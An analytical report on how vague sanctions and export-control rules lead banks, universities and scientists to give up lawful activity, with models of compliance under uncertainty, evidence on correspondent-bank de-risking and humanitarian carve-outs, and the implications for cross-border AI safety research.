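# Overcompliance with vague rules and its effect on cross-border AI safety work

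## Why people give up more than a rule forbids

On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, released a handbook for authors that linked to a US government sanctions search tool. NeurIPS (2026) later admitted that the tool covers far more restrictions than the conference has to apply. Researchers at sanctioned institutions could not tell how far they could still publish, edit or review there. The organisers apologised on 27 March, according to The Transmitter (2026), and corrected the link.

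Overcompliance means giving up an activity that a rule does not forbid, for fear that someone might treat it as a violation. The chilling effect is the loss of lawful activity because people fear punishment, whether or not the authorities ever punish anyone. For example, a university lawyer who refuses a permitted project out of this fear is overcomplying, and if many lawyers reason the same way, the chilling effect is the loss of such projects across the field.

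Lawyers who study sanctions have worked out the idea of overcompliance in the most detail. *Sanctions Overcompliance* (Verdier, 2023) says that a firm overcomplies when it refrains from an otherwise desirable dealing with some link to a sanctioned country or person, even though the law does not require the firm to refrain. The dealing must be otherwise desirable because a laboratory that never wanted a foreign partner loses nothing by turning one away. A firm can overcomply by breaking off all dealings with a partner when the law bars only a few, by shunning people who are not on any sanctions list, or by following another country's rules that do not bind it. Many of the companies that left Russia in 2022 did more than one of these at once.

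*A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (2025), a chapter on how companies respond to sanctions, distinguishes companies that avoid lawful business because they have weighed the risk from those that avoid it because they have misunderstood how the law applies to them. NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, which would put it in the second group. A correct explanation may be enough for someone who misread a rule, but it may do little for someone who understood the rule and judged the risk too high.

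### Safety work across borders and the rules around it

Three kinds of AI safety work are relevant here. In joint research, scientists in different countries work together on questions such as how to detect when a model is deceiving its users. They design experiments, exchange code and data, and write up the results. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards work, often done before release. Evaluations involve more than one country when a company gives a foreign body such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to a model, or when testers in two countries swap questions, methods and results. Incident reporting means telling a foreign developer, authority or colleague about a harm, a near miss or a flaw, such as a way to get round a model's safeguards.

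All of this work moves technical information to foreigners, which export controls regulate. These laws require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, the main set of controls for items with both civilian and military uses.

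These rules can apply even when nothing crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States as a deemed export. US law treats the release as an export to that person's country, according to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its researchers. The rule does not cover naturalised citizens or permanent residents. A conversation in a Californian office can therefore need a licence because of one participant's nationality. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the order extended to the company's own non-citizen employees.

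According to the Stony Brook guide, most university research doesn't have this problem because the information is either uncontrolled or excluded from the rules. The rules don't cover published information. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) lists the usual routes to publication: subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, and conferences that the interested public can attend. The fundamental research exclusion also exempts research intended for open publication. Such research qualifies even if no journal accepts it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

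The exclusion has conditions that matter a good deal for safety work. Under the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, it covers results that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may read a draft before publication to check that it does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets. But once a researcher or company decides to keep results restricted, controlled information in those results becomes subject to the regulations again. The exclusion also does not cover controlled software that someone provides so the research can begin.

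A joint paper on interpreting neural networks easily meets these conditions. An evaluation of whether a model could help someone build a weapon does not, and neither does a report on an unfixed flaw, because responsible testers withhold the dangerous parts. Withholding them makes the work safer, but it can also take the work out of the exclusion. Work that is subject to the regulations doesn't always need a licence. That depends on the information, the destination and the recipient, so somebody has to work out the answer.

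A sanctions list names people and organizations with whom a government forbids some or all dealings, depending on the list. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps several. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that US persons generally may not deal with anyone on the principal one, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List, and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to someone on it. Other OFAC lists forbid much less, in some cases only buying and selling a company's shares. OFAC's search tool covers all of these lists together.

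Checking whether a name is on the list is also not enough, because OFAC's 50 Percent Rule extends the restrictions on SDNs to any unlisted entity in which blocked persons together own at least half. The rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches.

The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* merges OFAC's lists with others from the Commerce and State Departments, and the legal effects of being listed vary widely. Dealings with someone on the Denied Persons List are unlawful if they would breach the order that denied that person export privileges. A name on the Unverified List is a "red flag" for the exporter to resolve before going ahead. The Entity List imposes a licence requirement for particular exports. The official advice after a match is to check further,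 which may lead to a prohibition, a licence application or just a closer look at the end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that a collaboration with a body on the Entity List needs no licence under that list so long as it stays within fundamental research. A research office that cancels a joint paper because a Chinese university's name produced a match may therefore be giving up lawful work.

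### A model of caution under an unclear limit

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, gave the underlying problem a mathematical form. A person chooses a level of some activity, *x*, and gets a benefit *B*(*x*) from it. There is a legal limit, but the person learns where it lies only afterwards, when a court or agency decides. *F*(*x*) is the chance that the limit turns out to lie below *x*, which makes it the chance of being in violation. *L*(*x*) is what a violator pays. The person picks the *x* that makes this expression as large as possible:

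*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*)

At the best choice, the gain from a little more activity just equals its expected cost. That gives the first-order condition:

*B*′(*x*) = *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*) + *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*)

The right-hand side has two terms. The first, *F*(*x*)*L*′(*x*), is the increase in the penalty from more activity, multiplied by the probability of a violation. The second, *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*), is the increase in that probability, multiplied by the whole penalty.

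Calfee and Craswell compare the person's choice with the level that would be best for society, *x*\*. They assume that *L*(*x*) equals the harm the activity does to others, so at *x*\* the marginal benefit equals the marginal harm. The slope of the person's expected gain at that point is:

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*)

The first term is positive and encourages too much activity, because people may get away with it and leave others to bear the harm. The second is negative and encourages too little, since doing less lowers the chance of being penalised. Uncertainty can therefore make people reckless or timid, depending on which term is larger. Timidity is more likely when even a slight violation carries a heavy penalty and the risk of being penalised rises steeply with activity.

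The effects of strict and lenient errors do not cancel out, even if courts make both equally often. Calfee and Craswell give an example in which errors fall evenly around the socially best level and overcompliance is still the likely outcome, unless that level is close to zero. Risk aversion makes people even more cautious. Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, quotes Calfee and Craswell's 1986 conclusion that, under ordinary damage rules, moderate uncertainty normally distributed around the best level will deter too much.

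Stevenson is not much troubled by overcompliance in criminal law, arguing that conduct close to a crime seldom has much social value. That is a fair point about burglary, but it applies poorly to safety testing. A detailed exchange about how a model might help someone make a pathogen is close to what export controls exist to stop, and may also lead developers to fix the safeguard.

If the fine is fixed, the person maximises *B*(*x*) minus the fine times *F*(*x*). As an invented example, suppose a laboratory that cares only about its expected gain can make up to 10 exchanges a year with foreign evaluators, each worth 10 to it.

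| What the laboratory knows about the limit | Fine | Exchanges it makes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 6 | 120 | 6 | 60 |
| Anywhere from 3 to 9, all equally likely | 120 | 3 | 30 |
| Anywhere from 5 to 7, all equally likely | 120 | 5 | 50 |
| The limit is 6 | 50 | 6 | 60 |
| Anywhere from 3 to 9, all equally likely | 50 | 10 | 50 |

If the limit is known to be 6 and the fine is 120, the laboratory makes six exchanges, because making ten would earn 100 and incur the fine. If the limit is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 9, the average is still 6, but a fourth exchange carries a one-in-six chance of the fine, an expected cost of 20 for a gain of 10. The fifth and sixth each add the same expected cost and gain. The laboratory therefore stops at three, where it runs no risk of a fine. The government would record no violations, even though the laboratory had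 given up half of the exchanges that the average limit permits.

Narrowing the range to between 5 and 7 restores two of the three lost exchanges. The sixth exchange is still lost because it now has a 50% chance of leading to a fine.

Lowering the fine to 50 reverses the result. Under the wide range, each extra exchange between 3 and 9 adds a little over 8 in expected fines and earns 10, so the laboratory keeps going. Past 9 it is certain to be in violation and another exchange doesn't raise the fine, so it makes all ten. Yet it would have obeyed a known limit of 6 under the same fine, since stopping there earns 60 and continuing to ten earns only 50 after the fine. In this example the switch from ten exchanges to three comes at a fine of 70, so a vague rule produces too little compliance when the fine is small and too much when it is large.

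Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, thinks the comparison with a social optimum is often useless, because in fields such as corporate tax nobody knows what the optimum is. He instead measures compliance by the probability that an authority would find the conduct lawful, which largely removes the ambiguity. In his simulations, which he concedes are not a proof, greater certainty generally makes people's positions more likely to be lawful and leaves them better off. Likewise, when the invented laboratory knows the limit, its conduct is always lawful and its expected gain is the highest in the table.

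Raskolnikov also describes how overcompliance can decline over time. Lawyers settle on a shared reading of a vague term even without official guidance, and clients press them to accept less and less effort as sufficient. If that holds outside tax and corporate law, some of the caution that follows a new rule should fade on its own. It probably fades slowest where few cases arise and few lawyers see them, as in cross-border AI testing.

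### Causes that clearer wording would not remove

The model includes one cause of caution, doubt about where the limit lies. Verdier lists six causes, only some of which are about wording.

The first reason is unclear law. Verdier imagines an American who runs a Russian joint venture. Because the venture is a Russian company, it may trade with sanctioned Russians, but she may not take part, and it is unclear whether she could stand aside from those deals and still run the business. A foreign testing institute with an American director could face a similar problem. The uncertainty is worse when outsiders cannot read the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the June order on Anthropic's models, the reasons for it or its legal basis.

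Enforcement can be unclear even when a rule is well drafted, because an agency may read the rule more broadly than the people who have to follow it. US courts defer heavily to agencies on national security. In one case that Verdier discusses, Federal Express argued that it could not know what was in the millions of packages it carries each day, but an appeals court upheld the Commerce Department's view that it was strictly liable for helping to deliver controlled items. Wilful violations of the main US sanctions statute carry up to 20 years in prison, and banks have paid very large fines. Careful drafting helps, but a record of restrained enforcement may help more.

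People also withdraw because they expect the rules to tighten. Banks may cut off a Russian bank that no government has yet put on a sanctions list because they think it will be next. This caution can be sensible even when everyone understands the current rule, because the rule may change. Long research projects seem more exposed to this risk than single payments, because a change halfway through can waste years of work.

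Overlapping jurisdictions add to the problem because someone subject to several countries' rules tends to follow the strictest one on each point. One government cannot fix this by improving its own rules, and it can make the problem worse. The European Union's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to obey certain US sanctions, and Verdier reports the argument that some companies respond by leaving a country such as Iran altogether and giving another reason, such as reputation. An organisation's public reason for withdrawing may therefore not be the real one.

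Companies may also give up permitted business because compliance is expensive. Verdier points out that even if the law defines the boundary perfectly, checking every transaction may cost more than the business is worth. Clearer wording reduces the cost of checks but doesn't eliminate it. Both cost and doubt played a part in the response to the G7's cap on the price of Russian oil. The governments wanted the oil to keep flowing at a lower price, but according to *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*, some companies reportedly stopped serving Russian energy exports at any price because they feared breaking complicated rules by accident.

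Of these causes, reputation has the least to do with what a rule says. By one count that Verdier cites, more than 1,200 companies left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and many had no legal duty to go. Some would have left even without sanctions. Similarly, if a university drops a Chinese partner to avoid bad press, better guidance on export law will not restore the partnership.

Clearer wording directly addresses unclear law, helps somewhat with enforcement and cost, and does little about the rest. Verdier defends some vagueness because it makes rules harder to evade.

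### Who pays the penalty and who gets the benefit

Calfee and Craswell's formula includes only the benefit to the person deciding. Suppose that each exchange in the worked example earns the laboratory 10 and is also worth 30 to other people, who get safer models. When the laboratory cuts back from six exchanges to three, it loses 30 and everyone else loses 90. It still stops at three because it weighs only its own gain of 10 against an expected fine of 20.

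Verdier finds this pattern in humanitarian aid. Exceptions in sanctions law allow banks to process payments for food and medicine but do not require it, and many of the payments are so small that even moderate checks make them unprofitable. The bank would be held responsible for a mistake, while a refusal harms the people who need the medicine. Safety work plausibly has the same structure, since a warning about a dangerous flaw mostly protects people who never hear of it. This is an argument by analogy and has not been measured, and a developer also benefits when a foreign tester finds a fault before release. The same division can exist within a single organisation, where the compliance officer who approves a project answers for any violation but the researchers get the credit for a good result.

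The same four questions apply to every case, from banks under sanctions to the reporting of AI incidents. The first is what the rule required. The answer has to come from the rule's text, because inferring it from people's reactions would count obedience as overcompliance. The second is what people gave up beyond that, which is often the hardest part to count because refusals leave fewer traces than fines do. The third is how much of the withdrawal was due to vagueness rather than cost, reputation, expected tightening of the rule or a government's real wish to stop the activity. The fourth is what happened when someone clarified the rule. If people came back, vagueness had probably kept them away. If they stayed away, either there was another cause or the clarification still left too much in doubt, as the range of 5 to 7 did for the laboratory's sixth exchange.

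## Banks that dropped lawful customers under sanctions and money-laundering rules

Banks de-risk when they refuse or drop whole groups of customers instead of judging each customer's risk. A bank that stops serving every remittance shop, or every bank in a small country, is de-risking even if most of those customers obey the law. According to LexBlog's summary, the US Treasury's strategy on de-risking lists three main groups of customers harmed: smaller money services businesses, nonprofits working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments. All three tend to move money across borders.

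The rules mostly called for banks to run checks. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Financial Action Task Force, the global watchdog on money laundering, recommends that a bank handling another bank's cross-border payments reveal who all the parties are and investigate its own customers. Sanctions law also bans dealings with listed persons. Outside the few countries under a near-total embargo, neither set of rules requires a bank to stop serving a country.

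### How a payment crosses a border

When a shop in Ohio buys tables from a furniture maker in Croatia, their banks probably hold no accounts with each other. Instead, the Croatian bank, called the respondent, keeps a dollar deposit at a large international bank, called the correspondent. To pay, the shop has its bank send dollars to the correspondent, which adds them to the Croatian bank's deposit. The Croatian bank then credits the furniture maker. If no single correspondent links the two banks, more banks join the chain, and any of them can delay the payment.

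Correspondent banks also provide letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once the seller proves it has shipped the goods. A small exporter who has never met the buyer and could not easily sue in the buyer's country might not ship without one.

When a correspondent closes a respondent's account, all the respondent's customers lose that payment route, including thousands whom the correspondent never reviewed. A replacement is hard to find because few banks offer correspondent accounts. Borchert and colleagues cite research showing that the five largest American banks hold 92% of all US trade finance claims. In 2013, 73% of correspondent banks were based in the United States or Germany. By 2019 the two countries' share had fallen to 60%, and banks elsewhere had only partly filled the gap, which made payment chains longer and more expensive.

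De-risking can affect whole regions. In *The new iron curtain*, a report by the trade finance magazine GTR on the years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, an official at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development says de-risking has hit Armenian banks hard and Central Asia even harder. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a charity often has no contact with the correspondent banks in the middle of the payment chain. A bank the charity has never dealt with may therefore delay a payment that satisfied the charity's own bank.

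### The fines on HSBC and BNP Paribas

In December 2012 HSBC paid US$1.9 billion after a US investigation into money laundering and sanctions evasion, the largest fine of its kind up to then. According to Verdier, HSBC also promised prosecutors that the whole group would follow the strictest anti-money-laundering standards found anywhere it operated, and would screen payments in every country and currency against OFAC's lists. US sanctions did not directly bind some of HSBC's foreign affiliates, so their screening after 2012 could look like overcompliance even though HSBC had agreed to it in the settlement.

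In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas was fined US$8.9 billion for violating US sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. It had set aside only US$1.1 billion. Menu (2026), in *Mapping the implementation of compliance, a financial industry quagmire*, describes a "seismic shock" among European banks. Also in 2014, the US Department of Justice made clear that it could bring a case in an American court over any transaction in the world that threatened the integrity of the US financial system.

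Foreign banks risked liability under US sanctions because dollar payments usually pass through an American correspondent bank. US law forbids causing a violation as well as committing one, so a foreign bank that routed a sanctioned customer's payment through New York could be liable for causing the New York bank to process it. Many foreign banks had removed the names of sanctioned countries or parties from payment messages, a practice known as stripping. They argued that their own offices had already checked the payments and that they only wanted to keep American filters from delaying lawful ones. The argument failed, and many paid large fines. Verdier concludes that a bank that tries to follow the exact limits of the law can end up looking as if it is evading sanctions.

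Neither HSBC nor BNP Paribas was fined for serving lawful customers, but the fines changed how other banks weighed the risk. The penalty, Calfee and Craswell's *L*(*x*), was several times what a large bank's own lawyers had expected, and the government's claim to worldwide jurisdiction made banks more likely to have to pay it. Banks seem to have reasoned like the invented laboratory, which makes fewer exchanges under a higher fine even though the rule is no vaguer. They also hired more staff to check customers, so correspondent banking, which had never earned much per payment, became riskier and more expensive. Borchert and colleagues show the result in payment-network data, where the concentration of the business changed little between 2012 and 2014 and then rose steadily as banks left.

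The two cases involved different bodies of law, and Verdier warns against applying complaints about one to the other. Money-laundering checks are meant to separate criminal payments from innocent ones. Nobody gains when a bank turns away an innocent customer, so de-risking there is close to pure waste. Sanctions are meant to put economic pressure on many people with some tie to a state, including some who have done nothing wrong, in the hope of changing its leaders' behaviour. A bank that refuses more Russian business than it has to may be adding to pressure that the government wanted anyway. But governments have deliberately exempted many humanitarian payments from sanctions, and refusing those defeats the purpose of the exemption.

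### What exporters lost

The most careful study of the damage, by the economists Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas, Karolin Kirschenmann and Alison Schultz, covers exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. Correspondent banks had withdrawn from these countries mainly because authorities in the banks' home countries were enforcing financial-crime rules more strictly, so the evidence bears more on money-laundering rules than on sanctions.

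Nobody publishes a list of ended correspondent banking relationships, so the economists relied on surveys. Interviewers asked the chief executives of 20 important banks in the four countries how many correspondents they had at different dates, and a 2019 online survey covered three more banks. The economists then mapped the banks' branches and matched them to company accounts. They counted a town as affected from the first year it had a branch of a bank that had lost a correspondent.

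They paired each exporter in an affected town with one in a town where no bank had yet lost a correspondent. The two firms had to be in the same country and industry and to resemble each other in export sales, assets and productivity. This left 23,751 exporters in 706 villages, towns and cities. In simplified form, the effect on an outcome *Y* in year *k* after the loss is:

effect(*k*) = [*Y*(affected, *k*) − *Y*(affected, −1)] − [*Y*(unaffected, *k*) − *Y*(unaffected, −1)]

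Year −1 is the year before the loss. The first bracket is how much the affected firms changed, and subtracting the second removes changes that would have happened to both groups anyway, such as those caused by a recession. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the loss. In their main estimates, the economists found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the loss, though they did find small differences with a second statistical method.

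The 2023 draft of Borchert and colleagues gives these effects for firms near affected branches, with the estimates for sales and jobs converted from logarithms to percentages:

| Outcome, compared with similar firms elsewhere | Year of the loss | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of exporting | −3.8 points | −16.5 points | −35.2 points |
| Export sales | no clear change | −53% | −82% |
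| Total sales | no clear change | −24% | −28% |
| Number of employees | no clear change | −10% | −12% |

Firms sold somewhat more at home after a few years, but not enough to make up for the lost exports. The table covers every exporter in an affected town, including those that banked elsewhere. If firms could easily have switched to an unaffected bank nearby, the effects should have been small.

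A later version of the study compares firms by their main bank instead of by the branches near them. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a newspaper reprint of a column by two of the economists, reports its results. Firms whose main bank lost a correspondent became 5.2 percentage points less likely to keep exporting in the short term and 19.8 points less likely after four years. By then their export revenue was 57% below that of similar firms. Smaller and younger firms suffered most, as did firms whose bank had few correspondents, since losing even one could leave the bank without enough ways to pay abroad.

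*Broken Relationships*, the latest version of the paper by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, is forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*. It keeps the main findings that exports fell substantially, domestic sales offset only part of the loss, revenue and employment fell, and some firms closed.

The four-year figures in the table are somewhat less reliable because fewer firms and suitable comparisons remain by then. The second method in the 2023 draft, which averages over all the years after a loss, still shows a heavy effect on firms that nobody had accused of anything. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to export, and their export sales were about 29% lower.

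The economists also compared trade figures for 17 countries in emerging Europe before and after the BNP Paribas fine. Export growth fell by 8 percentage points more in countries that lost many correspondent banks than in those that lost few, and import growth fell by 24 points more. They consider this comparison less reliable than the one between firms. Countries differ in many ways, and many other things affected the region's trade in 2014.

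All these figures measure the harm from banks' withdrawal, and not every withdrawal was overcompliance. Some respondent banks had weak controls, and a correspondent that left after examining one of them was responding to a real risk. Borchert and colleagues advise respondent banks to bring their procedures closer to international standards. The exporters' losses are therefore roughly an upper limit on the harm that overcompliance did to them.

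It is harder to say how much of the withdrawal came from unclear rules. In late 2019 the economists asked 131 local banks why correspondents had left, and 91 banks in 28 economies completed the survey. Asked for the most important reason, 37% said the business did not bring in enough to justify the cost of the extra checks, and 32% pointed to stricter enforcement of the rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 3% chose weaker demand from customers. The respondents were the banks that had lost correspondents, so they were partly guessing at the correspondents' motives.

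The two leading explanations are cost and fear of enforcement. Vagueness is not one of them, though it could be part of both. Part of what a bank spends on checking a customer goes to working out how much checking is enough. The law firm Perkins Coie writes that banks have historically justified de-risking by citing the "complex and sometimes ambiguous" requirements of US money-laundering law. On this evidence, cost and fear of enforcement were the main causes of de-risking in correspondent banking, and vagueness made both worse.

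### Charities and the UN exemption

Aid organisations had complained for years that banks delayed or refused their transfers. CNAS's *International and Domestic Implications of De-Risking*, testimony given to a congressional subcommittee in July 2018, described a direct effect on humanitarian assistance to the people who most need it. A CSIS commentary dates the growth of the problem from 2015.

Governments eventually tried to remove the legal doubt. On 9 December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, by fourteen votes to none with one abstention. The resolution created a carve-out, a provision that places a named kind of activity outside a prohibition. Payments and goods needed for humanitarian aid or other basic human needs do not violate a UN asset freeze (Debarre 2024, *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions*). Previously, exemptions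 varied between sanctions programmes.

The carve-out covers only asset freezes, not other UN measures, and protects only certain organisations, chiefly UN bodies, international organisations and charities that take part in UN-coordinated relief. These organisations must make reasonable efforts to keep benefits away from sanctioned people. The Council at first approved the carve-out for only two years for the sanctions on ISIL and al-Qaida, which apply in places such as Syria, Yemen and the Sahel.

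In the United States, OFAC followed within two weeks by issuing general licences across its sanctions programmes. These are published permissions that anyone who meets their conditions may use without applying. The accompanying guidance covered how much a bank needs to check. As quoted by Verdier, it allows a bank to "reasonably rely" on the information it has in the ordinary course of business, unless it knows or has reason to know that the payment falls outside the licence. This comes close to a safe harbour, a set of conditions that protects anyone who meets them from liability.

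Other governments went further than the resolution required. According to Debarre, by late 2024 the European Union had put humanitarian carve-outs into 34 of its 41 sanctions programmes, 31 of them in the resolution's words. Shared wording helps banks subject to several governments' rules because they have fewer versions to reconcile. When the United States announced new sanctions on Yemen's Houthi movement in January 2024, it delayed them by thirty days so that banks, shippers and charities could learn what would stay lawful.

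Aid organisations then reported that banks were investigating, delaying and rejecting fewer of their transfers. The Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid organisation, recorded a 40% drop in de-risking within nine months of the resolution. CSIS repeats this figure without saying how many transfers it was based on. CSIS also describes a charity whose bank had withheld money for work in Yemen. The charity's staff met the bank's head of compliance, explained the resolution and the US licences, and got the payment approved. That bank's objection seems to have come from doubt about the law, because an explanation removed it.

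Some governments had feared that sanctioned groups would exploit the carve-out to obtain aid. Two years later, both Debarre and CSIS found no reported evidence of this. Both argued that the Council should renew the carve-out for ISIL and al-Qaida, and both had funding from governments with a stake in it. Ireland, which had negotiated the resolution with the United States, paid for Debarre's paper, and the US aid agency supported the CSIS commentary. The absence of reports is encouraging, but weaker evidence than an audit.

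### Refusals that continued after 2022

The improvement was fragile. According to CSIS, the Norwegian Refugee Council reported a 300% increase in de-risking as of November 2023, after new conflicts broke out, although the carve-out was in force and nobody had narrowed it. CSIS blames uncertainty among banks and false information about the conflicts, and says that after the 7 October attacks on Israel, de-risking delayed transfers and left aid workers in Gaza short of cash. Banks had reason to worry about who might end up with the money, how a regulator would later view the payment, and how the press would cover it. A clearer sanctions exemption helps with the concern about regulators but hardly at all with the others.

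In June 2025 the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* described de-risking as an increasingly prominent challenge. Transfers to places under sanctions or counterterrorism measures still often faced long delays, and banks sometimes rejected them outright. The organisation attributes this to complex and ambiguous regulation. It is an interested party, but it also has more direct experience of failed transfers than most researchers.

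Banks in general show little sign of relaxing either. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2025), surveyed ten deposit banks and found that they were rejecting a growing share of account applications from companies and other legal persons. Many of those rejections may have been justified, and they involved accounts rather than aid transfers, so they are weak evidence of how banks treat charities in particular.

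Refusals continued partly because the resolution clarified only some of the rules. Debarre notes that aid workers still face counterterrorism and money-laundering measures with no humanitarian carve-out. A bank that is satisfied a payment complies with sanctions still has to consider whether that payment could get it into trouble under money-laundering law.

Habits also change slowly after a rule is clarified. One aid organisation told Debarre that a humanitarian exemption for Somalia, adopted in 2010, had only recently changed how banks and others behaved. This is one organisation's impression, but it suggests that a study done a year or two after a clarification could easily miss most of its effect.

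Cost is the reason that no exemption can remove, since a bank is still free to refuse a lawful payment that loses it money. Its expected profit on a payment can be written as:

*f* − *c* − *pL*

Here *f* is the fee, *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance of a penalty and *L* is the size of the penalty. In an invented example, a small charity transfer earns the bank a $40 fee and costs $60 to check. If the bank sees a one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty is $100, and the bank expects to lose $120 on the transfer. If a new licence removed the legal risk entirely, the bank would still expect to lose $20 and would still refuse the transfer.

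With the licence, a larger transfer with a $100 fee and the same checks would go from an expected loss of $60 to a profit of $40, so the bank would process it. The small transfer needs cheaper checks. If the bank can rely on information it already has and spend only $35 on checking, the small transfer earns $5 and goes through. The guidance on reasonable reliance may therefore matter more to small charities than the licence.

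Banks will always have to spend something on checks, though, because evaders could easily use a bank that made none. Checks may cost more per payment for a bank that has already left a country, because its staff no longer know the local customers. For these reasons, Verdier expects the 2022 measures to help only slightly, and suggests that governments might have to subsidise the checks on humanitarian payments.

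In 2024 the Norwegian Refugee Council brought together experts from 15 international financial institutions in the European Union, Switzerland, Britain and the United States to ask what banks need. Earlier talks had called for better legal protection for banks that handle aid transfers to high-risk areas. Such protection would reduce *p* and *L*, but on small payments the bank would still have to weigh a fee of a few dollars against the staff time needed to read the file.

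## Scientists who withdrew from collaboration after prosecutions

Scientists who break export law risk prison as well as fines. In September 2008 a jury in Tennessee convicted John Reece Roth, an engineering professor, of letting two foreign graduate students see military research data and of taking some of it to China. According to *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, an account by the Air Force's own investigators (OSI), this was the first conviction for a deemed export, meaning one that takes place inside the United States.

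### What John Roth knew

Roth broke the Arms Export Control Act, which requires a licence to export anything on the US Munitions List, including technical data about weapons. According to the Sixth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), the Air Force hired a company that Roth partly owned to develop plasma actuators, devices that could help steer small military drones. The company was hired in 2004, and Roth, who taught at the University of Tennessee, worked on the project as a consultant. His subcontract for the second phase stated that export controls applied, and it barred foreign nationals from the work.

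Roth still proposed to bring in Xin Dai, a Chinese graduate student. The company objected, so he and the company agreed that an American student would handle the controlled data while Dai worked separately at the university. Roth saw no need for the separation, and Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. When Roth tried to replace Dai with an Iranian student, an administrator sent him to the university's export control officer. He told her the research was already public. She concluded the data was controlled, told him so by email and phone, and warned him not to take anything from the project's second phase abroad. In May 2006 he flew to China with a printed weekly report, a flash drive holding more reports, and a laptop containing a weapons proposal.

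The appeals court rejected Roth's argument that prosecutors had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. It held that a defendant must know his conduct is unlawful but need not know which list or provision makes it so. The court also approved the trial judge's instruction that jurors could not convict for conduct that resulted from negligence, a mistake or a good-faith belief that it was lawful. Roth received a 48-month prison sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

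Most of this should reassure a careful scientist. The rule was not vague to Roth, because the export control officer had told him how it applied. A scientist who consults an export control officer and follows the advice is unlikely to be convicted of a crime. The ruling is less reassuring for early-stage research. Roth pointed out that the project would first test the actuators on commercially available aircraft, but the court held that the controls cover every stage of work whose final aim is military. The protection for honest mistakes also applies only in criminal cases, not to strict liability of the kind the Commerce Department imposed on Federal Express.

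### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to counter national security threats from China, according to *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022), a client note from the law firm Skadden. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) quotes him as naming universities and research institutions among the targets that needed protection.

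The government had grounds for concern. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) documents the harm that US–China tensions did to science, but it acknowledges that many US policies were a response to forced technology transfer in China and significant corporate espionage by China. A funding agency also has an ordinary interest in knowing whether a scientist it pays has a second employer.

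Most of the academic cases concerned research integrity, above all failure to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on federal grant applications, and had little to do with espionage or with exports like Roth's. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated and that prosecutors charged two dozen of them. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that the programme had found very little evidence, if any, of stolen trade secrets.

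The best-known case was against Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later the government dropped all charges and admitted it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, ran separate investigations. On 20 August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities calling for inquiries into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and that 90% of the cases concerned resources or activities in China.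 Some scientists lost their jobs or had their funding suspended, and a few faced criminal investigation.

In most of these cases, the rule required scientists to report foreign support when they applied for a grant, but it didn't forbid them to write papers with Chinese colleagues. A scientist who had reported everything and still dropped a Chinese coauthor out of fear was overcomplying.

The chance of being charged was small. *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) counts 99,000 US researchers who collaborated with Chinese researchers in 2018. If all the academics in Xie and colleagues' figures came from that group, the government openly investigated about one in 660 of those 99,000 and charged about one in 4,100. Scientists of Chinese descent faced higher odds, because most of the cases were against them.

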